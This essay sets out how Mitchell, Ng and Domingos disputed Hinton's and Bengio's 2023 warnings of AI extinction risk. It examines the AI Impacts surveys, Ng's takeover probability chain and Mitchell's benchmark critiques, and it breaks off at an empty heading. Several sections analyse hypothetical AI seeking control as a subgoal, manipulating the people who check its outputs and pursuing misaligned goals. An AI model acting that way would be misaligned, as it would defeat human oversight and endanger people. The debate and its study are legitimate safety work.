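# How Melanie Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Pedro Domingos answered Hinton's and Bengio's warnings about AI

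## The warnings of spring 2023 and the researchers who disputed them

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped found modern research on neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. In the spring of 2023, both men warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Other AI researchers, including Melanie Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Pedro Domingos, disputed the warning, and the argument was still going on in 2026. Here, "skeptic" means a researcher who doubts that AI is likely to cause extinction, though a skeptic may worry a good deal about its other harms.

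Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a future in which people survive but can never again overrule their machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do, though researchers disagree about how much counts as "most" and how to test for it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

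People in the debate switch between these terms. Time magazine reported that Hinton and Bengio each expected AI that outperforms humans "at all tasks" within 5 to 20 years. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio used a less demanding standard, calling an AI "superhuman" if it beats people at "a vast array of tasks". He thought an AI could be a serious threat without meeting even that standard.

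### What the two men did

Hinton started working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field thought they were a dead end. He helped develop backpropagation, a procedure that measures the error in a network's output and works backward to correct the network's connections. Bengio devised word embeddings, which turn words into patterns of activity that a network can compute with. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who developed the networks most used for recognizing images, as Communications of the ACM reported in *Neural Net Worth*.

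OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Their fears included propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us.

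Bengio signed the letter, for reasons that at that point had more to do with politics than with extinction. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that machines could now pass for people in conversation, that this threatened democracy, and that commercial competition was pushing companies to cut corners. He also mentioned autonomous systems that might become harmful, but as a longer-term risk that was hard to predict. He added that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous. He probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind.

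Hinton did not sign. On 1 May the New York Times published an interview in which he announced that he had left Google, his employer since 2013, and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. Hinton later told an interviewer, Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could talk to the Times. Many people had taken his departure for a resignation in protest, which would have been better evidence of how strongly he believed his warning than a planned retirement is, though he did say that he could not have spoken freely on Google's payroll.

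On 30 May both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, although OpenAI and Google had rejected the pause two months before. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that the organizers kept it short to include scientists who might disagree on the likeliest risks or the best remedies. As a result, the Statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and people who put the chance at 1% or at 50% could both sign it.

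### Why they changed their minds

Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He came to doubt this partly because of a comparison of sizes, which Hamilton (2023) described in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that if a network can hold that much with a hundredth of the connections or fewer, it may have a better learning algorithm than we do.

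Machines also have an advantage that brains lack, because many copies of one model can run on different computers, and whatever one copy learns, all the others can have at once. In a talk covered by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton contrasted this with the "long, painful process" of teaching another person quantum mechanics. In March he had told CBS that he used to expect "general purpose A.I." in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

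Hinton argued that smarter machines would be dangerous because of the goals they might adopt. He said that someone would eventually let these systems set their own subgoals, and that a capable system would find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with almost everything else. It would not need a body, because a system much smarter than people, and trained on everything they have written about manipulation, could get them to act on its behalf. The argument about copies describes something engineers already do when they spread the training of a large network over many machines, but the argument about control was a prediction about systems that nobody had built in 2023.

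In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of advanced AI. He followed the reasoning but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do than reassured by those failures.

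GPT-4's reasoning particularly influenced Bengio. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked ingredients for slow, deliberate thought, which psychologists call "system 2". GPT-4 was plainly better at this than its predecessor, yet as far as he could tell its makers had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training or better data. He also had research under way that he thought might close the rest of the gap. So he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In the FAQ he gave the same range for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence, which suggests that he reached these figures by judgment rather than calculation.

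Bengio read the research on AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", which is a reason to worry about a short timeline.

Bengio had laid out his reasoning that May in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He started from the premise that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine must be possible. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. A superintelligent system whose goals did not reliably include human well-being could therefore do catastrophic harm, and someone could build one as soon as the principles were known. These conclusions all concern what *could* happen. Bengio raised the objection that people may never build such a system, and answered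 that one person might do it out of hatred, and armies or companies in a race might do it without meaning to.

### Why their standing counted as evidence

Alarm about AI was common in early 2023. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press story, listed Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among the worried and said that the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". Time introduced Bengio as someone who "understands what AI can do better than most". In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the New Yorker editor Joshua Rothman said Hinton was important because he had believed in neural networks when nobody else did and had "ultimately been proven right".

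The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed notable signatories, including the two most cited computer scientists (Hinton and Bengio), people who wrote the standard textbooks, and three Turing Award winners. The third winner, after Hinton and Bengio, was Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography. IT Brew (2023) noted that LeCun had not signed.

An argument from authority treats a claim as more likely to be true because of who makes it. This is often reasonable, since few newspaper readers can check a claim about neural networks for themselves. Hinton's and Bengio's understanding of neural networks is not seriously in doubt, but a separate argument is needed to show that it enables them to judge where the technology leads.

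Bengio's FAQ happens to show why. He invited readers to put a probability on each of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals depart from what people intend.
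- D: even then, existing defenses will protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio supplied no numbers, but if all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is about 19%. If only the chance that defenses hold rises, from 50% to 90%, the risk falls below 4%.

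A lifetime of work on neural networks bears directly on A and to some extent on C. It is little help with B, which is about human malice, or with D, which depends on things like computer security, public health and the competence of governments. Bengio agreed. He wrote that the poll "requires background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI", and elsewhere he said that AI researchers, who are used to running controlled experiments, must reason more like social scientists on these questions. He may well have thought harder about defenses than most people have, but he won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

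Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun nevertheless remained by far the most optimistic of the three. They had shared the Turing Award for the same body of work and still disagreed about the danger, so knowledge of neural networks does not settle how dangerous AI is. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached their conclusion "without talking to each other", which would give their agreement some weight. Their published arguments are less independent, because Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in May with explaining why digital minds would outstrip biological ones.

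### Mitchell, Domingos and Ng

All three skeptics are also AI researchers, with knowledge of different parts of the subject, so a reader who wants to defer to experts will find them on both sides.

Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems. For her doctoral thesis under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, she wrote Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles with strings of letters, such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Her later research concerns how people and machines form abstract concepts and draw analogies, so she is more expert in working out what a machine has understood when it gets an answer right than in building large networks.

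Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team who is not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell, criticized Hinton in the same weeks on other grounds. Courthouse News reported in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* that she faulted him for keeping quiet during his years of influence at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020, and for now skipping over discrimination and abuse already under way "to worry about something farther off".

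Pedro Domingos is professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. He is known among researchers for Markov logic networks, which he developed with Matthew Richardson. These networks attach weights to logical rules so that a program can reason with rules that are usually but not always true. General readers know him for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which he presents neural networks as one of five schools of machine learning and looks for a single method to unite all five.

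Ng's background is the closest to Hinton's and Bengio's. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, the team that brought large neural networks into Google's products, and later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, where he ran an AI group of 1,300 people. He once directed Stanford's AI laboratory and still teaches there as an adjunct professor.

He also has a good deal of money and work tied up in AI. *Dr. Andrew Ng*, a profile from NACD, an association of company directors, describes him as managing general partner of AI Fund, executive chair of LandingAI, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and chair and cofounder of the online course provider Coursera. AI Fund began backing start-ups in 2018 with $175 million. Amazon added him to its board in April 2024. Rules that slowed AI development could cost him money, and readers may fairly bear that in mind when he argues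 against such rules.

People on both sides had commercial interests in AI. The chief executives who signed the Statement were selling it, and some critics told the Associated Press that the executives' dire warnings advertised the power of their products. Hinton had invested in the AI company Cohere and said in May 2023 that he would keep his stake. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, considered the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

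## The first replies in 2023 and what was said back

Melanie Mitchell began replying within days of the pause letter. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she described the public discussion as "prosaic ethical concerns blended with anxious hype, with a dash of apocalyptic doom". In April she checked the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a statistic that many people were citing as proof that the experts were afraid.

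### The surveys of AI researchers

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against the harms of technology, used the statistic in a widely shared talk called "The AI Dilemma". He and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also used it in a New York Times essay comparing AI to an airplane that half its engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing. When the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about the statistic, he answered "Don't trust one survey", according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*.

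The number came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI. The group wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Of those, 162 answered the question behind the claim, about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Half of them, 81 people, put the chance at 10% or higher. Mitchell drew attention to the figure of 81, as Techdirt noted in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and the survey did not convince her. Sundin calculated in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 162 answers from 4,271 people was a response rate of 4%.

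Mitchell was right about the 81, and "half of AI researchers" was a careless way to describe them. But the 4% figure makes the survey look worse than it was, because most of the 738 never saw that question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group shows most questions to a random fraction of participants so that it can ask more questions. In the 2023 edition, on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A random sample of 162 is enough to estimate the share among all 738 to within about eight percentage points. The 3,533 people who did not reply at all are the more serious problem, because they may have held different views.

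The answers also depended on the wording. A separate group of 149 people answered a broader question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, without the words about control. Their median answer was 5%, against 10% for the narrower question. But the narrower event cannot be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Chance may explain part of the gap, since different people answered the two questions, but in 2023 one wording again produced a median of 10% while the others produced 5%. Sundin pointed out that Harris and others had quoted the higher figure. He also cited a question on the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The 559 people who answered it gave, on average, a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one.

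AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, writing to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six venues, and got 2,778 replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Techdirt had criticized the 2022 survey because no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results of both surveys in October 2025.

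Some researchers objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume that machines will one day beat humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how humanity might die out. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has had funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

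Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

This does not answer Dietterich's further complaint that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues are fairly close to him on that point, writing that the respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The forecasts support this. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds for every *occupation* until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

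Grace also discussed an experiment by Karger and colleagues that casts doubt on the 5%. The researchers first showed people the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then had them state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than under the ordinary wording. Grace replied that, as far as she knew, nobody had repeated the result, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to write 5%. That seems right, but such a large effect, if it holds up, would make it hard to rely much on any single figure.

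AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. On 31 October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they were still unpublished in March 2026. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew noted in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) that this survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that extinction was not the main concern when researchers were asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?". Grace objected that only 4% of the people contacted had responded, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023. The two surveys' findings are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about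 disinformation.

Mitchell's check seriously weakened the slogan, but the larger survey still showed considerable concern among researchers. One can no longer say that hardly anyone in the field takes extinction seriously, though counting researchers cannot settle how large the risk is.

### Domingos on the pause letter

Pedro Domingos made his case mostly in short posts and interviews. His fullest reply of 2023 was to the pause letter, which Bengio signed and Hinton did not, and it did not address the *Statement on AI Risk*. On Twitter he called the letter an "April Fools' joke" that had come out a few days early. He gave his reasons that spring in the London Futurists podcast episode *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos*, which Calum Chace wrote up in *Pedro Domingos*.

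Domingos thought the alarm was far out of proportion to what the systems could do. GPT-4 had read the entire web, so people took it to be as smart as a human who had done the same, but he considered it stupid. A person who has seen a couple of pictures of one breed of dog can recognize many other breeds as dogs, and none of the five schools of machine learning in *The Master Algorithm* had a clear path to that ability. He could understand the public overrating such a system, but he was shocked that genuine AI experts had done so. Bengio was one of the experts who had signed, and Domingos plainly did not think their expertise made the warning more credible.

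Domingos predicted that AGI would take "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", meaning 10 to 1,000 years. This barely overlaps with Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI. Domingos also said that AGI within ten years was about as likely as his being struck by lightning, which he said he did not worry about at all. That is hard to reconcile with his own range, because if ten years is a plausible lower limit, the chance of AGI by then ought to be small but worth some thought.

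Domingos's argument about control does not depend on the date, and it comes closest to answering Hinton, who feared that a capable system would adopt subgoals of its own, above all getting more control. Domingos accepted that subgoals might arise. But he argued that people write the system's objective function, the formula that scores how well it is doing, and can keep checking its outputs for violations of the limits they set. He said that solving AI problems is "exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy", so a powerful AI need not escape our control.

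Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check takes almost no time, so a person can safely use an answer from a machine that is far better at arithmetic. The harm from a business plan or a piece of political advice, however, may appear only after people have acted on it. The argument is weakest in the case that worried Hinton most, where a machine manipulates people, because those people include the ones checking its answers. Writing the objective function also doesn't guarantee that a trained network will pursue what its designers intended, which was Bengio's concern. Domingos speculated that checking might one day be most people's full-time work.

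His policy conclusion was the opposite of the one the letter's signatories reached. He argued that if the danger is stupid systems deciding who gets a loan or goes to jail, the remedy is to make them smarter. And since criminals will go on improving their AI, he thought halting everyone else's would be like freezing the design of police cars while getaway cars got faster. He wanted some researchers to study existential risk, but suspected their work might prove useless because AGI would be so unlike current AI.

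Domingos later made a similar argument in a TRT World television interview, *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, responding to Connor Leahy, who had warned that AI might doom humanity within a year. By August 2024, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, he was arguing for faster AI development.

### Ng's letters and Hinton's reply

Andrew Ng also opposed the pause, and discussed his reasons online with Yann LeCun in April. He answered the Statement about a week after it appeared, in a newsletter piece called *Existential Risk?*, subtitled "I Don't Get It!". Ng named Hinton and Bengio among the signatories he respected. He struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, but he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, "especially given the high regard" he had for some of the people who were worried. Their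 standing made him want to find out what they meant, but it did not persuade him.

In the meantime, Ng gave some reasons for doubt. He cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the fear of extinction. The AI Impacts survey that autumn cast some doubt on this, though a respondent could put the risk at 5% without joining the alarm. Ng also recommended a website that collects old panics about new technology, including a fear that elevators would cause brain fever. The site leaves out warnings that proved right, so it cannot show how often alarm is mistaken. Ng himself noticed that this time, unlike before, prominent scientists were among the worried.

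Over the following months, Ng talked to people who feared extinction, including Hinton. He described their concerns at Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some worried that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought an AI might wipe us out unintentionally, much as people have driven other species to extinction. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could no more prove it wouldn't happen than prove that radio waves from Earth wouldn't bring aliens to destroy us.

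The complaint about vagueness was fair as applied to the Statement, which describes no path to extinction. The comparison with aliens was less fair, because nobody has evidence that aliens are coming, whereas several companies had announced that they were trying to build AGI.

Ng also argued that the warnings themselves did harm. He said high school students had been apprehensive about AI because they did not want to be part of something that might end humanity. He disclosed that the students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in the portfolio of his own AI Fund. He did not say how many students felt this way. He also feared that lobbyists for large companies would persuade governments to require licenses for large AI models. Big companies could afford to comply, but the rules would hinder open-source AI, which outside developers can use and modify.

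Ng put this more bluntly in an October interview with the Australian Financial Review. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human ...". Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a "big-tech conspiracy" and countered, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

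Ng's newsletter had reported much the same about Hinton's departure at the time, in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. The reply was reasonable evidence of Hinton's sincerity, even if he had always meant to retire at about that age. But Ng had not accused Hinton of lying, and had written in the Halloween letter that many people with such worries were sincere. Hinton's departure could not settle whether companies were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

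LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. VentureBeat reported that he also said some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk but wrong. Meta was releasing its own models openly, so it also had an interest in whether open models were banned.

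None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, since a company can exaggerate a real risk for profit and an honest scientist can be mistaken. Motives matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. This was roughly true of the Statement, which contained no argument and relied on its signatures to persuade, so it was fair to ask what the chief executives who signed it stood to gain. But Hinton and Bengio had also given their reasons in public, and readers could examine those without knowing about either man's finances.

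Ng's investments and teaching companies gave him an obvious interest in optimistic students and light regulation. That is a good reason to want independent evidence about the frightened students, but it does not refute his view of extinction. He stated that view most precisely for the US Senate.

### Ng's estimate for the Senate

Late in 2023 Ng submitted *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* for a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. He wrote that he had now spoken to many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk, but said of extinction, "I just don't get it". He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people overestimate the probability of disasters they can easily picture. He wanted something better than "simply appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions", which ruled out the list of names on the Statement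 on AI Risk and the AI Impacts surveys.

Ng proposed to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each and multiply. For an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years, he gave these figures:

- One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
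- It gains the ability to kill every human, perhaps with nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he did believe that the risk was "vanishingly small".

This improved on appeals to reputation, because anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. But the result is very sensitive to those numbers. If each step had a 10% chance, the product would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Ng supported his first figure by saying that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. That is limited evidence about systems built decades later, and a system can know what people want without aiming for it.

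The second figure is open to a different objection, which is that multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one leading system has gone wrong because of a flaw in how everyone trains AI, its rivals may well have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be much higher than 1%. Ng's third step also requires everyone to die, so his estimate leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The AI Impacts questions about disempowerment included those futures, which accounts for some unknown part of the gap between his figure and the survey's 5%.

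Ng argued that AI might give someone planning a biological attack useful advice, just as ChatGPT can advise someone on winning an Olympic medal, but that the laboratory work would remain very difficult. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would probably use AI to create many new cures before a poorly funded terrorist group could use it to create a weapon. He thought AI that easily finds computer security flaws would favor defenders, who can then fix them, except where a powerful attacker such as a hostile state faced a weaker target like a regional bank.

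He concluded that governments should regulate applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and not the underlying technology. He thought regulating large AI models made no more sense than regulating high-horsepower motors, since a motor of any size can go into a dangerous machine. The comparison assumes that AI is a tool, so it will persuade people who already think that. But this is the point in dispute, since Hinton feared that AI would acquire goals, which no motor does.

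Ng asked Congress to fund federal agencies to gather better evidence by working out realistic scenarios and estimating the odds of each. In October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had asked for much more, urging companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

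## Mitchell's case against claims about general intelligence, 2023 to 2025

While Ng estimated the chance that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, Melanie Mitchell asked how anyone could tell that machines were approaching human intelligence. She had worked out much of her answer before ChatGPT existed. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) tried to explain why AI researchers so often expect too much too soon. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Disappointment and a loss of funding have repeatedly followed such hopes, in periods researchers call "AI winters". When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, during one of these winters, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

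### Four fallacies about intelligence

Mitchell blamed four mistaken assumptions. One is that success at a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples included the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". The GPT-3 example now looks weaker, because GPT-3 led to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which could do many more kinds of work, and Bengio saw no sign that this had required a new method.

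Researchers also tend to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. A team at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but its program had mastered Go, and charades was still far beyond any AI in 2021. Mitchell listed complex mathematical problems among the other tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained that evolution has had a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing how difficult they are. Mitchell thought Andrew Ng had made this mistake in 2016, when he said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

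A third mistake is to describe programs with words for human abilities. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. After machines beat people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. In a later newsletter post, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, she repeated as a "mantra" that a machine can beat people on such a test without being better than them at the ability the test is named after.

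The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer with enough capacity and the right software would be as intelligent as a person. Here Mitchell quoted Hinton, who had said that the brain has trillions of connections and the biggest networks only billions, "but I'm sure the hardware people will fix that". She countered with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. For example, evidence including everyday metaphors suggests that people build many of their abstract concepts on physical ones.

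She used this last point against two well-known stories about catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up all the Earth's resources to make paperclips, its only goal. Stuart Russell imagined one that fixes the climate by eliminating people. Mitchell objected that these machines are supposed to be brilliant yet have no common sense. In people, intelligence is tied to emotions, desires and a practical understanding of the world, and she thought it "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated".

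The first three fallacies are reasons to distrust short timelines. They lower the risk of catastrophe only if a machine has to reach human-level intelligence before it becomes dangerous and people use the extra time to make it safe. Bengio had rejected the first condition in his FAQ. The fourth fallacy would matter more, because it would apply at any date. But it lowers the risk only if no machine can become capable enough to overpower people without acquiring something like human values. The evidence that such capability and values go together comes from human beings, and is weak evidence about machines that engineers build in a very different way.

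Mitchell gave no date or probability of her own. She cited surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2060, and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that machines would pass that level in the mid-2020s. The four fallacies don't show how far to discount Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years, and nobody can check them against events as they could a forecast. She might fairly say, though, that any figure of hers would be falsely precise.

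### What a test score shows

Mitchell answered Hinton and Bengio by name in July 2023, six weeks after they signed the Statement on AI Risk. In her *Science* column *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023), she quoted Hinton's view that machines were "very close" to being more intelligent than us, and Bengio's view that superintelligence was closer than most people had expected a year earlier. She called these "extraordinary claims" that needed extraordinary evidence. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored highly on the bar exam and other tests meant for people, and Mitchell gave three reasons to be careful with such scores.

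A machine may have seen the test questions before. OpenAI had searched GPT-4's training data for exact matches with the test questions, but that method misses questions with slightly different wording. Critics noticed that on one coding test GPT-4 did much better on problems published before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones. Machines may also do worse when a question is reworded. A Wharton professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, so Mitchell asked it about the same concept in other words and got an incoherent answer. Some machines also rely on shortcuts. One system that classified skin tumors relied partly on whether a photograph showed a ruler, because rulers seldom appeared in photographs of harmless tumors.

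Mitchell wanted AI researchers to test machines as carefully as psychologists test children. One researcher had given GPT-4 40 tasks that psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-4 correctly answered that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, and it solved nearly all the other tasks too. A team of researchers then varied the tasks systematically and concluded that language models relied on "shallow heuristics".

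The column is a better reply to Bengio than to Hinton. Bengio had been struck by how well GPT-4 reasoned, and Mitchell warned that people are tempted to see understanding in fluent language even when there is none, as some users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. Hinton had argued mainly from how networks store and share knowledge, which has little to do with exam results. Mitchell's demand for extraordinary evidence is also better suited to deciding what to believe than to deciding what precautions to take, since people insure their houses without such evidence that a fire is coming. Her criticism is a reason to think the risk is lower only if the weaknesses she found last and affect the abilities a dangerous machine would need.

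A single reworded exam question proves little, but Mitchell later collected much better evidence. She described it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. She modeled her approach on that of the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who investigated Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to read people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

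Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar check on letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had written Copycat to solve. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell invented alphabets in which some letters were swapped or symbols such as % replaced letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

Mitchell's group also studied the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that show pairs of colored grids and ask the solver to work out the rule that turns one into the other. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The group gave o3 and two other models a simpler version and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the answer grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90%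 for people. Some of the models' other rules depended on accidental features, such as the size of the numbers that represented colors.

This shows that a score on ARC can overstate how well a model reasons. It also shows that the models usually found the right rule, which would have been surprising in 2021. Mitchell noted that scores can also understate a model's reasoning. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the rule correctly but failed to produce the correct grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

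### What AGI means and where goals come from

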